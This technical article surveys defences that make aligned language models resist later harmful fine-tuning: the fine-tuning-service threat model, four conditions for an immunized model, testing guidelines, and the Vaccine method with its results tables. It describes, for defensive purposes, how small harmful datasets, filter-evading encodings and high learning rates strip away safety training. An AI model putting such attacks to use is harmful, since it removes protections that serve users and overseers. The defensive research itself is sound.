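# Immunizing language models during alignment against later harmful fine-tuning

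## How a fine-tuning service can undo safety training, and where this defence acts

Large language models acquire their abilities through pre-training, in which they learn to predict text. A pre-trained model will often help with a dangerous request about as readily as with an innocent one. Developers therefore add safety training, or alignment, which teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests or answer them harmlessly. In the autumn of 2023, several research groups independently found that a short period of further training on data in which an assistant complies with harmful requests could bring the unsafe behaviour back. This is called harmful fine-tuning, even when the person supplying the data meant no harm. In immunization, the developer changes the model before anyone else can train it, aiming to make harmful fine-tuning fail or take more effort while ordinary fine-tuning still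 works. The methods described here do this by changing the safety training itself.

### One alignment, many customers

Much of the research is about fine-tuning services. A company that wants a model for its own paperwork or house style uploads examples, and the provider trains its model on them and hosts the result. OpenAI opened a self-serve version for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and later said that thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models.

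*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the service as a two-stage pipeline. In the alignment stage, the provider makes a pre-trained model safe. It may use an alignment dataset, which pairs harmful prompts with safe answers, or reinforcement learning from people's judgements of which answer is better. In the fine-tuning stage, the provider trains the aligned model on whatever data a customer has uploaded. The provider usually doesn't repeat the safety training afterwards, because doing so for every job would cost too much and might also spoil the skill the customer paid for.

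In this scenario, the customer controls only the data. The provider holds the weights and chooses the loss, algorithm and training settings, although some services let the customer choose a few of these settings. The provider may also inspect the uploaded data and remove parts of it. A malicious customer might want a model that gives harmful answers, or might want to get the provider into legal trouble, since the answers come from the provider's own servers. According to the survey, careless customers, who collect data in the course of business and never check it, are more common.

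### What a training step does

A model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, and fine-tuning means adjusting them further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The loss measures how far the model is from the example answers. For language models it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each successive piece of the answer, so it is low when the model would have written that answer anyway. The gradient of the loss records how the loss would change if each weight moved a little. Training repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient and steps against it:

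$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

Here $w$ denotes the weights, $L$ the loss, and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the step size. An epoch is one pass through the dataset.

Most of the experiments use LoRA, a variant of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. It replaces each weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $W$ stays fixed and only the two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ are trained. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and thin matrices of width 8, that means training about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

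None of this machinery distinguishes good examples from bad ones. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, make the point by splitting the ordinary update for a batch of $B$ examples into its two parts (leaving out a constant for answer length):

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{B}\Big(\sum_{\text{benign}} \nabla \ell_i + \sum_{\text{harmful}} \nabla \ell_i\Big)$$

Each $\ell_i$ is the loss on one example. The harmful examples move the weights towards complying with harmful requests while the benign ones move them towards the customer's task, and the step is the sum of both effects.

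A customer's dataset can weaken a model's refusals even on topics the data doesn't cover. In the survey's experiments, tuning an aligned model on purely harmful data gradually lowered its loss both on those examples and on harmful examples it had never seen. The harmful score, which is the share of unsafe answers, rose as well. Tuning the same model only on a harmless task barely changed that score.

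### The standard test

Researchers mostly measure the problem with variants of one experiment, in which they play both parties. They align a model and then build a customer dataset of $n$ examples. A share $p$ of these, the harmful ratio, pairs harmful prompts with harmful answers, and the rest comes from an ordinary task. SST2, which asks whether a line from a film review is positive or negative, is a common choice, and so is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After fine-tuning on the mixture they take two measurements:

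- The harmful score is the percentage of answers to unseen harmful prompts that a classifier marks as unsafe.
- Fine-tune accuracy is the model's accuracy on fresh examples of the benign task.

A defence should keep the first low without lowering the second for the customer, which covers part of the four conditions for an immunized model.

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) ran an early version of this test in *Vaccine* on Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion weights. They started from the release without safety training and aligned it on 2,000 harmful prompts with safe answers, using plain supervised alignment (SFT), the usual baseline. Their customer dataset had 1,000 examples, which combined a benign sentiment task, SST2, with harmful examples from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful prompts with safe and unsafe answers. At $p = 0.1$, 100 of the examples are harmful and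 900 are benign, and the model is trained on each one 20 times (20 epochs). Each score is calculated from 500 test prompts. The last column gives the scores for the same model tuned on the same data without any alignment first.

| Harmful ratio $p$ | Harmful score, aligned (%) | Fine-tune accuracy, aligned (%) | Harmful score, never aligned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.6 | 94.2 | 34.2 |
| 0.01 | 49.8 | 94.4 | 65.6 |
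| 0.05 | 52.6 | 94.8 | 81.0 |
| 0.1 | 55.2 | 94.4 | 77.6 |
| 0.2 | 60.0 | 94.2 | 79.2 |

The aligned model's harmful score is 11.4 points higher after fine-tuning on the worst dataset than on the clean one, but its accuracy is the same. A provider that checked only whether the customer's task worked would miss the change. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) counts the attack as a success because good task performance conceals the loss of safety.

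More data makes the mismatch worse. When Huang and colleagues raised the number of examples from 500 to 2,500 with $p$ held at 0.05, the harmful score rose from 49.6 to 61.4. Accuracy also rose, from 93.0 to 95.8, so the model would have looked better to the customer. Nguyen and colleagues report the same pattern on GSM8K with a harmful ratio of 20%.

The aligned model gives unsafe answers to nearly half of the harmful prompts even when the customer's data are clean, so the table shows a weak alignment getting weaker rather than the collapse of a model that reliably refused. With 500 test prompts, chance alone can move a score near 50 by about four points either way. The rise across the whole range of $p$ is too large to be chance, but the step from 0 to 0.01 could easily be noise.

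In the top row, the model that never had any safety training looks safer than the aligned one. Fine-tuning on clean SST2 data cut its harmful score from 72.6 to roughly 34. Huang and colleagues looked at the answers and found that SST2 had taught the model to reply with one word. When someone asked how to make counterfeit money, it replied "counterfeit", which the classifier correctly marked as harmless. A model can thus get a low harmful score by giving useless answers, and a fine-tune accuracy of 95.6% on a one-word task won't reveal this. Research groups also define the two scores differently. The survey lists papers that have GPT-4 grade harmfulness on a five-point scale and others that only search the answers for set phrases, so harmful scores from different papers are often not comparable.

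### Before, during or after

A provider can intervene at three points in this pipeline. Alignment-stage defences change the safety training so that the model better withstands later harmful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning-stage defences change the customer's training run, for instance by mixing safety examples into the data or penalising movement away from the aligned weights. Post-fine-tuning defences repair the finished model, for instance by setting the weights most involved in harmful answers to zero. *Surgery* (2026) also lists filtering harmful text out of the pre-training data as a separate, earlier category.

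The obvious remedy is to screen the uploaded data. The survey tested one moderation model, found that it passed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly rejected 3.64% of harmless ones, and concluded that simple filtering is not enough. That conclusion looks a little hasty given the table above. A filter with those error rates would reduce the harmful ratio of a 1,000-example dataset from $p = 0.1$ to just under 0.01, where the aligned model's harmful score was barely above its value on clean data. The better argument against relying on filters is that attackers adapt. The survey describes attacks that encode harmful examples or alter them until they pass the filter, and others that use no openly harmful data.

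The main argument for acting at the alignment stage is that it takes less computation overall. Alignment happens once, while anything done during or after fine-tuning is repeated for every customer. Timings from Huang and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Their alignment-stage method, Vaccine, takes about 0.73 seconds per training step on Llama2-7B, compared with 0.37 for plain alignment, which adds about two hours over their 20,000-step alignment run. One of the rival defences they tested mixes 500 safety examples into each customer's 1,000. If a fine-tuning step takes as long as a plain alignment step, this adds about twelve minutes to every job, so Vaccine starts to save time overall at around the tenth customer. Real alignment datasets are much larger than the 2,000 examples used here, which would raise the break-even point, but a service with hundreds of thousands of jobs would still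 pass it.

The drawback is that the provider must fix its defence before fine-tuning begins. In the setting of *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, the defender never sees the customer's data and doesn't know $p$, so the same aligned model has to cope with a range of attacks. Many methods assume that the provider has a harmful dataset for simulating an attack, but a fair test requires that its examples differ from the attacker's. Nguyen and colleagues add that an alignment fixed in advance may fail against fine-tuning with many steps or a large learning rate, because the defence cannot adjust.

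A provider that runs the fine-tuning could defend at every stage, and *Antibody* changes both the alignment and the fine-tuning. There is some reason to think that such combinations will be necessary. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested methods from before, during and after tuning under one protocol, and found that a defence built for one phase rarely held against attacks from another.

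### When the attacker holds the weights

That option disappears once a developer publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads them can choose the data, the loss, the learning rate and the number of steps, and can start again from the original copy if an attempt fails. No provider can filter the data or repair the result, so any protection must already be in the weights at release. Work on immunization for hosted services and for released models therefore shares many mechanisms, but the requirements differ greatly. A defence for a hosted service may only need to withstand a few thousand steps at settings the provider considers sensible, whereas a defence for released weights has to withstand settings chosen to break it.

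Commercial practice has been drifting towards the harder case. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company stopped accepting new organisations for self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and its remaining customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Some newer services give customers more control over training. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) says that Tinker customers control the data, the training loop, the loss and the rewards, while the company runs the machines and stores the results. With Together AI's *Together Post-Training*, customers also write the training loop, and they own the resulting model. Such a provider could still refuse a customer or inspect a finished model, but it no longer decides how the model is trained, so a defence that works only at the provider's preferred settings would give it little protection.

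## The four conditions an immunized model should meet

Whether a defence works depends on who is attacking and on what other users lose. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for calling a model immunized: resistance, stability, generalization and trainability, though the last is optional. The paper draws on earlier attempts to make models difficult to misuse, and some of the same ideas had also appeared in work on image models.

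### Making misuse expensive

A large pre-trained model reduces the data and expertise people need to build a new system, useful or harmful. In *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues proposed task blocking, which means training a model so that it is hard to adapt to a chosen harmful task but still performs well on the desired ones. Their algorithm simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the starting weights so that the simulated attack fails. In a small test, they largely prevented a BERT-style language model from learning to identify people's gender, while it could still classify their professions. The simulated attacks lasted 16 steps, and the real ones lasted up to 1,000. They measured success by how much data and computation an attack needs compared with training from scratch. If fine-tuning needs as much as training from scratch, the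 released model no longer helps the attacker.

Researchers working on image models soon found the trade-offs. In *IMMA*, Zheng and Yeh (2023) took versions of Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, from which an earlier method had erased one kind of object, and tried to teach the object back with 20 pictures. Averaged over ten kinds of object, a classifier recognised the erased object in 45.5% of generated images without their protection and in 2.2% with it. However, the protection also made the model worse at generating the other nine kinds of object, reducing their recognition rate from 70.6% to 49.3%.

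In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) protected an image classifier against learning a new ten-way classification task, a harmless stand-in for a forbidden one. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, the protected model reached 15.2% accuracy, little better than guessing. An unprotected model reached 84.8%, and a model trained from scratch reached 62.7%. After 50 epochs with each of two other optimizers, the protected model reached 75.6% and 78.8%. The researchers estimated that this took about ten times the effort of training from scratch, so the protection made the forbidden task harder to learn but did not prevent the model from learning it.

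Rosati and colleagues express this kind of cost as a training budget. Their attacker has an aligned model and a harmful dataset, and trains the model to lower its loss on that dataset until the budget runs out after $T$ steps. They assume the attacker has enough harmful data but can't afford to train a large language model from scratch. A customer of a fine-tuning service spends the budget on the provider's fees, which often depend on the amount of text processed.

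### The conditions in symbols and words

Let $M_t$ be the ordinary aligned model after $t$ steps of fine-tuning and $M^*_t$ the immunized model after the same number of steps, so $M_0$ and $M^*_0$ are the models at release. The function $f$ measures how harmful a model's answers are, and $g$ measures how well the model performs harmless tasks. The defender chooses a threshold $\phi$, the highest harmfulness they will accept.

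Resistance comes in two strengths. Under strong resistance, harmful fine-tuning never takes the model past the threshold, however long the attacker trains:

$$f(M^*_t) \le \phi \quad \text{for every } t$$

Under weak resistance the model does eventually pass the threshold, but only after more steps than the attacker can afford:

$$t_\phi > T, \quad \text{where } t_\phi = \min\{t : f(M^*_t) > \phi\}$$

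Rosati and colleagues describe the aim of weak resistance as making $t_\phi$ as large as possible. Comparing $t_\phi$ with $T$ turns that aim into a pass-or-fail test. Both versions assume that the model is safe at release.

Stability means that the defence leaves the model's harmless abilities roughly where they were, on some reference dataset $D_{\text{ref}}$:

$$g(M^*_0, D_{\text{ref}}) \approx g(M_0, D_{\text{ref}})$$

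Both sides of this formula describe models that nobody has fine-tuned yet. Rosati and colleagues add that an immunized model shouldn't be less safe in other ways, such as by being easier to trick with a cleverly worded prompt.

Generalization requires a model immunized with one set of harmful examples, $D_{\text{harm}}$, to resist an attacker's training on another set, $D'_{\text{harm}}$, that shares no examples with the first. In-domain generalization covers new examples of the same kind of harm, such as toxic comments that the defender never saw. Cross-domain generalization covers a different kind of harm, as when the defender uses toxic comments and the attacker trains on answers to dangerous questions. Cross-domain generalization is much harder, and Rosati and colleagues leave open how much of it to expect.

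Trainability means that the immunized model learns a harmless task $D_{\text{ok}}$ as well as the ordinary one does, in about as many steps:

$$g(M^*_{t_1}, D_{\text{ok}}) \approx g(M_{t_2}, D_{\text{ok}}), \quad |t_1 - t_2| \le \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the delay that the defender will tolerate. This condition is optional because a model that nobody can train for anything is still protected against harmful training. Rosati and colleagues recommend it anyway, because they expect that many people with no bad intent would try to undo the defence if they couldn't fine-tune released models for ordinary purposes. A fine-tuning service must meet the condition, since its customers pay to train models.

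### Two invented models

Suppose a provider's aligned model gives unsafe answers to 4% of harmful test prompts. The provider sets $\phi$ at 10%, guesses that an attacker can afford 2,000 steps, and will accept a delay of 50 steps on harmless tasks. It then tests two immunized versions, with these made-up results:

| Measurement | Ordinary model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to pass $\phi$, new examples of the harm used in the defence | 60 | 2,600 | over 20,000 |
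| Steps to pass $\phi$, a different kind of harm | 60 | 400 | over 20,000 |
| General knowledge test at release (%) | 62 | 61 | 61 |
| Steps to reach 85% accuracy at sorting invoices | 300 | 330 | over 20,000 |

Model A has weak resistance to the kind of harm the provider prepared for. This resistance generalizes in-domain, since the attack used new examples, but not across domains, where 400 steps are enough for an attack to succeed. Model A is stable, having lost one point on the knowledge test, and trainable, with a delay of 30 steps. Model B resists both attacks for as long as the provider tested and is just as stable, but it isn't trainable, since it can't learn to sort invoices.

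A fine-tuning service would have to choose model A and find some other protection against the harms that A doesn't cover. A developer releasing weights might prefer model B. Whether A meets the resistance condition also depends on the price of computing. If that price falls by a third, the same attacker can afford 3,000 steps, and A fails even though the model hasn't changed.

### Defences that pass for the wrong reasons

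Model B resembles something that Rosati and colleagues produced in a small demonstration. They took Llama-2-7B-chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, and trained it further on the loss

$$L = L_{\text{refusals}} - \lambda L_{\text{harmful answers}}, \quad \lambda = 0.1$$

Lowering $L$ makes refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely. The immunized model was then attacked with 300 harmful examples in batches of four, for 75 steps. GPT-4 rated its answers to 80 other harmful prompts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). The original model had averaged 1.22, which served as the threshold, and the immunized model still averaged 1.22 after the attack.

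By then the model's answers were strings of unconnected words, which GPT-4 rated as harmless because it had instructions to rate only harmfulness. The model also failed to learn the benign task of turning descriptions of video games into structured records. It met the stability condition, because its loss on ordinary text before the attack had barely changed. Its resistance was fragile, since the attack succeeded at a slightly higher learning rate.

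The four conditions don't rule out this kind of collapse, because the formula for resistance involves only harmfulness and the formula for stability applies only at release. Rosati and colleagues prefer the word "immunization" to "self-destruction", partly because a defender may want the model to keep working after harmful training, but they didn't make that a condition. Such a condition would matter to a careless customer, who could otherwise lose a whole model to a few bad examples. Several later methods cause this collapse deliberately.

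Other useless defences also pass part of the test. A provider could replace all the weights with random numbers. No attacker in this threat model has the resources to rebuild the model, so it would meet the conditions for resistance and every kind of generalization but fail on stability and trainability. A defence that blocked only the defender's own harmful examples would do well when tested on those examples but fail against new ones. Zheng and Yeh found a real case when they raised the loss on the unwanted images directly, without simulating any fine-tuning. The resulting model produced poor pictures even when they adapted it to an unrelated object. No single score would catch all of these failures, so researchers need to report the conditions separately, as *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) does for resistance, general utility and trainability.

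### What the definitions leave open

In 2025, *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* by Zheng, Bai and colleagues still described the precise definition of an immunized model as unclear. One reason is that much of it depends on the defender's choices.

The defender sets the threshold. Rosati and colleagues suggest using the harmfulness of the original aligned model before any attack, which is strict only if that model was safe. They also mention a weaker standard, under which the immunized model need only end up less harmful than an ordinary model after the same attack, but they don't regard meeting it as a real defence. A set of answers with a low mean can still include a few very harmful ones. With 80 test prompts, a mean of 1.22 could come from four or five answers rated 5 and the rest rated 1. A provider worried about a few very dangerous topics would need a threshold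 for the worst answers as well as for the mean. Any threshold also depends on a definition of harm, which Rosati and colleagues acknowledge is contentious and may favour some groups over others.

The harm measure can mislead in both directions. Gibberish made the model in the demonstration look safer than a working model that refuses, and the one-word answers in the Vaccine experiments had a similar effect. The measure can also overstate harm when a model complies with every request but can no longer give useful help. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) found that some heavily attacked models look harmful by the usual score although their general abilities have collapsed. It therefore counts an attack as successful only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, falls by no more than 10% of its original value. This rule makes sense for deliberate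 attackers, who want a capable model. It is less suitable for a hosted service, where an abusive chatbot is a problem for the provider even if it is incompetent.

No finite experiment can establish strong resistance, because the threshold might lie one step beyond the end of the test. Rosati and colleagues accept this and think that strong resistance will need a theoretical proof. Even weak resistance is hard to measure. If attack $a$ needs $t_\phi(a)$ steps, a well-informed attacker will choose the cheapest, so the figure that matters is

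$$t_\phi = \min_a t_\phi(a)$$

taken over every attack that the attacker could use. Researchers can try only some of them, and the lowest figure they find is therefore at or above the true one. Apart from measurement error, incomplete testing can only make a defence look stronger than it is. The gap seems to be large in practice. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers put the best defences at several hundred.

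A longer test attack is more informative, but it only shows whether a defence holds for attacks up to that length. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) attacked six defences with three passes over 9,000 harmful examples. One defence, VAA, kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models, but they say they can't tell whether it would survive a longer attack. That result looks worse on the stability condition, because the defended model scored 0.425 on their capability tests before the attack began, compared with 0.664 for the ordinary model.

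A model also probably cannot have strong resistance and remain fully trainable. An attacker with the weights and unlimited training steps could in effect train the model again from scratch, using the released weights as the starting point. The threat model excludes attackers with that much money. For released weights, the realistic ideal is therefore probably weak resistance up to the cost of training from scratch, the yardstick Henderson and colleagues used.

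Rosati and colleagues limited the framework to supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, direct editing of the weights, or preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Yet in February 2024 they searched Hugging Face, a public library of models, and found several deliberately toxic or uncensored models that people had already made with preference training. The gap also affects hosted services, some of which now let customers choose the loss and the rewards.

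The generalization condition covers new data but not new training settings, although an attacker can change both. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, found that protection often overfits to the attacker that the defender simulated.

### How to test a defence

Rosati and colleagues address changed settings in their testing guidelines instead. They advise researchers to vary the learning rate from a value too low for the model to learn anything to one high enough to ruin it. This range covers every rate an attacker could usefully choose. They also advise attacking with as many examples and epochs as possible. The number of training steps alone is a rough measure of an attack's size, since one step may process four examples or several hundred. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) also compares earlier tests by the number of distinct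 examples and the batch size.

The attack data should share no examples with the defence data. A harder test is to leave a whole category of harm, such as animal abuse, out of the defence data and then attack with that category. Rosati and colleagues also want to know how few examples a defence needs, because no defender can collect everything an attacker might use. Their own demonstration falls well short of these standards. It used 300 training examples and one epoch, and they describe no separate set of examples for the attack. They say it is too weak to show resistance of either kind.

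For stability, they recommend standard ability tests rather than loss on ordinary text, which is a less direct guide to how a model will behave. For trainability, the benign task should be one the model does badly at first. If the model can already do the task, a high score after fine-tuning doesn't show that it learned anything. The video game task qualified because Llama-2-7B-chat initially scored about 0.1 out of 1.

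Finally, researchers should attack their own defence using full knowledge of how it works, and publish the conditions under which it fails. For example, if a guarantee assumes that the attacker uses ordinary gradient descent, they should also test the defence against a different training method.

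## Vaccine: training the model to withstand shifts in its hidden states

Vaccine is an alignment-stage defence in which the provider disturbs the model's hidden states during safety training, so that the model learns to give safe answers despite the disturbance. Huang and colleagues proposed it in early 2024, when they knew of only a few other groups working on defences. Vaccine needs only the alignment dataset, so the provider doesn't have to collect harmful answers.

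### Harmful embedding drift

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama2-7B. For every piece of the text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state or embedding, which the next layer takes as input. A refusal therefore depends on the hidden states staying close to those the later layers were trained on.

Huang and colleagues measured how a customer's data changes these hidden states. They gave the aligned model and the fine-tuned model the same examples from the alignment dataset and recorded the output of each attention layer, the part of the network that combines information from different places in the text. They calculated the distance between the two models' outputs. This distance grew with the harmful ratio $p$, an effect they named harmful embedding drift. The loss on the alignment dataset also grew, which means the fine-tuned model had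 become less likely to give the safe answers it had learned.

The drift follows directly from the change in the weights. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, and fine-tuning changes the matrix to $W + \Delta W$. The output becomes

$$(W + \Delta W)\,x = Wx + \Delta W x$$

and the extra term $\Delta W x$ is the drift. In deeper layers the input has usually shifted as well, which adds to the change.

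It is less clear that drift causes the loss of safety. Huang and colleagues call drift "the fundamental reason" in their introduction, but in their analysis they only conjecture that it is the cause. Their evidence is that drift and harmful score rise together as $p$ increases. The timing also roughly fits, since in one run drift began to climb at around step 1,000 and the alignment loss at around step 1,500. Models aligned with Vaccine also drifted less.

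All of this would also be true if drift were only a by-product. The customer's training changed only the attention layers, so any change in the model's answers had to show up in those layers' outputs, whatever its cause. The measure also treats every direction alike, so a shift that leaves refusals intact counts as much as an equally large one that removes them. Drift even grew with $p$, though less steeply, in a model that had never had safety training.

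A better test is to change particular parts of the hidden states and see whether refusals change. *Feature Drift*, a study of how chat training alters a model, identified internal features that had come to respond to harmful instructions, then intervened on them and confirmed that they control refusal. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) applies a similar idea to the loss of safety during later tuning. It tracks a single direction in the hidden states that strongly influences whether the model refuses, finds that this direction drifts, and constrains training to limit the drift. Both results suggest that the direction in which the hidden states move matters more than how far they move.

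Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), who include members of the Vaccine team, wrote in *Booster* that the root cause was still not fully known, and proposed harmful changes to the weights as a probable one. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* later combined Booster with Vaccine. The two explanations are compatible, since the weight change $\Delta W$ produces the drift $\Delta W x$. Vaccine could also work even if drift is only part of the cause, as long as training against disturbances makes refusals harder to remove.

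### Finding the worst disturbance

During safety training, Vaccine adds a small vector $\epsilon_l$, a perturbation, to the output of each layer $l$. The aim is to find weights $w$ that keep the alignment loss low even under the most damaging perturbation of a given size:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_w(x_i, y_i; \epsilon), \qquad \epsilon = (\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_L)$$

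Here $x_i$ is a harmful prompt, $y_i$ its safe answer, $N$ the number of such pairs and $L_w$ the loss with the perturbations applied. $\rho$ limits the combined length of the perturbations over all $L$ layers. The inner maximum is the highest loss that perturbations within that limit can cause, and the outer minimum is over the weights, which are trained to make that loss as low as possible.

Solving the inner problem exactly would take a search at every training step. Huang and colleagues instead approximate the loss by a straight line around the current hidden states:

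$$L_w(\epsilon) \approx L_w(0) + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \epsilon_l^{\top} g_l$$

where $g_l$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of layer $l$ rather than the weights. Let $g$ be all these gradients joined into one long vector. The sum in the formula is then the dot product of $\epsilon$ and $g$, which can be no larger than $\rho\|g\|$ when $\epsilon$ has length at most $\rho$. It reaches that value when $\epsilon$ points the same way as $g$, so the worst perturbation is

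$$\epsilon_l^* = \rho\,\frac{g_l}{\|g\|}, \qquad \|g\| = \sqrt{\|g_1\|^2 + \dots + \|g_L\|^2}$$

Suppose a model has two layers, two numbers in each hidden state, and $\rho = 2$. If the gradients are $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, their joint length is $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$. Multiplying each gradient by $2/5$ gives the perturbations $(1.2, 0)$ and $(0, 1.6)$, whose joint length is 2. The linear estimate of the rise in loss is $1.2 \times 3 + 1.6 \times 4 = 10$, compared with 8 if the whole perturbation went into the second layer. The formula perturbs each layer in proportion to how sensitive the loss is to it.

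The estimate is reliable only for small perturbations because the actual loss function is curved. Latent adversarial training, a concurrent method, addresses the same problem by taking several smaller steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. Huang and colleagues leave open which method achieves more for the compute it uses.

### Two passes for every step

Each training step in Vaccine goes as follows:

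1. The provider takes a batch of harmful prompts with safe answers, runs the model on it, and works backwards from the loss to get $g_l$ for every layer.
2. The formula above turns these gradients into perturbations.
3. The provider runs the model on the same batch again, adding each perturbation to its layer's output, and works backwards from the new loss to get a gradient for the weights.
4. The optimizer updates the weights with that gradient, and the next step begins with fresh perturbations.

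The finished model contains no perturbations, and the customer fine-tunes it as usual. Each training step with Vaccine takes about twice as long as an ordinary step because it needs two forward and two backward passes instead of one of each. Memory use rises only slightly, from 38.45 GB to 38.57 GB for Llama2-7B.

To save time, Huang and colleagues also tried perturbing the model only at regular intervals instead of at every step. With one perturbed step in 100, the harmful score after the attack was 51.0, compared with 50.4 for full Vaccine and 59.2 for plain alignment, and training took 2% longer than plain alignment. With one in 10,000, the score was still only 53.2, even though a run of 20,000 steps then contains only two or three perturbed steps. A model seems unlikely to learn to withstand disturbances from so few examples, and chance alone can separate two such scores by about six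 points, so this result may be noise.

### Results on Llama2-7B

The main experiment used the SST2 set-up described earlier, with $\rho = 2$. The learning rate for the customer's fine-tuning was a hundredth of the rate for the safety training. Huang and colleagues chose the low rate because a higher one strengthened the harmful effect without improving accuracy.

| Harmful ratio $p$ | Harmful score, SFT (%) | Harmful score, Vaccine (%) | Reduction (points) | Fine-tune accuracy, SFT (%) | Fine-tune accuracy, Vaccine (%) |
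|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.6 | 42.4 | 6.2 | 94.2 | 92.6 |
| 0.01 | 49.8 | 42.2 | 7.6 | 94.4 | 92.6 |
| 0.05 | 52.6 | 42.8 | 9.8 | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| 0.1 | 55.2 | 48.2 | 7.0 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| 0.2 | 60.0 | 56.6 | 3.4 | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| Average | 53.24 | 46.44 | 6.8 | 94.4 | 93.4 |

Vaccine has the lower harmful score in every row, and its accuracy is one point lower on average. The gap in harmful score averages 6.8 points, but it is already 6.2 when the customer's data are clean. From $p = 0$ to $p = 0.05$, Vaccine's score barely moves while the score under plain alignment rises by four points, which looks like real resistance. After that, Vaccine's score rises faster than the plain model's, and by $p = 0.2$ the remaining difference could be chance. Over the whole range, Vaccine's score rises by 14.2 points and the plain model's by 11.4.

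The Vaccine model also gave unsafe answers to 43.8% of the test prompts before any customer tuning. The experiment shows a poorly aligned model getting worse more slowly at first, but it can't establish resistance, which Rosati and colleagues define for models that are safe at release.

Vaccine's gain shrinks at high harmful ratios, but Huang and colleagues argue that such ratios are less common because ordinary screening would notice them. Their results suggest that the number of harmful examples matters more than the ratio. When they held $p$ at 0.05 and raised the dataset from 500 to 2,500 examples, Vaccine's harmful score rose from 41.4 to 55.4. Across the two experiments, the score follows the number of harmful examples quite closely. It is near 42 with up to 50 harmful examples, between 48 and 52 with 75 to 100, and between 55 and 57 with 125 or 200. A customer with a large dataset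 can therefore include 125 harmful examples while keeping the ratio low.

This may also explain the weak result on GSM8K, the school mathematics task, where Vaccine reduced the harmful score only from 68.4 to 65.0 and accuracy fell from 23.4% to 22.4%. Huang and colleagues used several thousand examples for this task because it is harder to learn, so the data included at least 200 harmful ones, and they trained for 50 epochs instead of 20. Vaccine reduced the harmful score much more on two tasks with smaller datasets, from 52.6 to 41.6 for sorting news articles and from 67.8 to 54.0 for answering open-ended questions. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) found in *Antidote* that training for many epochs or with a large learning rate easily defeats existing defences.

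### How strong the perturbation should be, and in which direction

With a larger $\rho$, the model trains against larger disturbances. In separate runs, Huang and colleagues varied $\rho$ and recorded the alignment loss at the start and end of the customer's fine-tuning, along with the usual two scores.

| $\rho$ | Harmful score (%) | Fine-tune accuracy (%) | Alignment loss, start | Alignment loss, end |
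|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.4 | 94.4 | 0.0040 | 0.0437 |
| 0.1 | 56.8 | 95.0 | 0.0041 | 0.0300 |
| 1 | 54.4 | 94.4 | 0.0047 | 0.0075 |
| 2 | 49.0 | 93.6 | 0.0051 | 0.0065 |
| 5 | 46.2 | 92.8 | 0.0059 | 0.0071 |
| 10 | 44.2 | 89.0 | 0.0077 | 0.0089 |

Going from the weakest perturbation to the strongest lowers the harmful score by about ten points but nearly doubles the error rate on the customer's task, from 5.6% to 11%. Most of the increase in errors comes in the last row. The starting loss also rises with $\rho$, since a model trained to withstand larger perturbations fits its safety examples less closely.

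The last column is a problem for the theory behind the method, which holds that drift makes the model forget its alignment data and that this forgetting produces harmful answers. Between $\rho = 0.01$ and $\rho = 1$, the final alignment loss falls by more than 80%, so the model forgets far less, yet the harmful score is the same. Between $\rho = 2$ and $\rho = 10$, the loss rises slightly while the harmful score falls. How well a model remembers its 2,000 safety examples seems to be a poor predictor of how it will answer new harmful prompts.

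The direction of the perturbation matters. Huang and colleagues replaced the calculated perturbations with random noise of various strengths. At one setting, the noise gave a harmful score of 56.0 and an accuracy of 73.8%, compared with 49.0 and 93.6% for Vaccine at $\rho = 2$. Stronger noise lowered the harmful score to 16.6, but accuracy fell to 46.6% on a task with two possible answers, where guessing would give about 50%. The low harmful score is misleading because the model was broken, as in the immunization demonstration.

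Random noise does badly partly because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular one. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, a random shift typically changes the loss by about one sixty-fourth as much as a shift of the same length along the gradient, and it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. Training with random noise therefore disturbs the model a lot but gives it very little practice against the shifts that threaten its refusals.

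### T-Vaccine: perturbing only some layers

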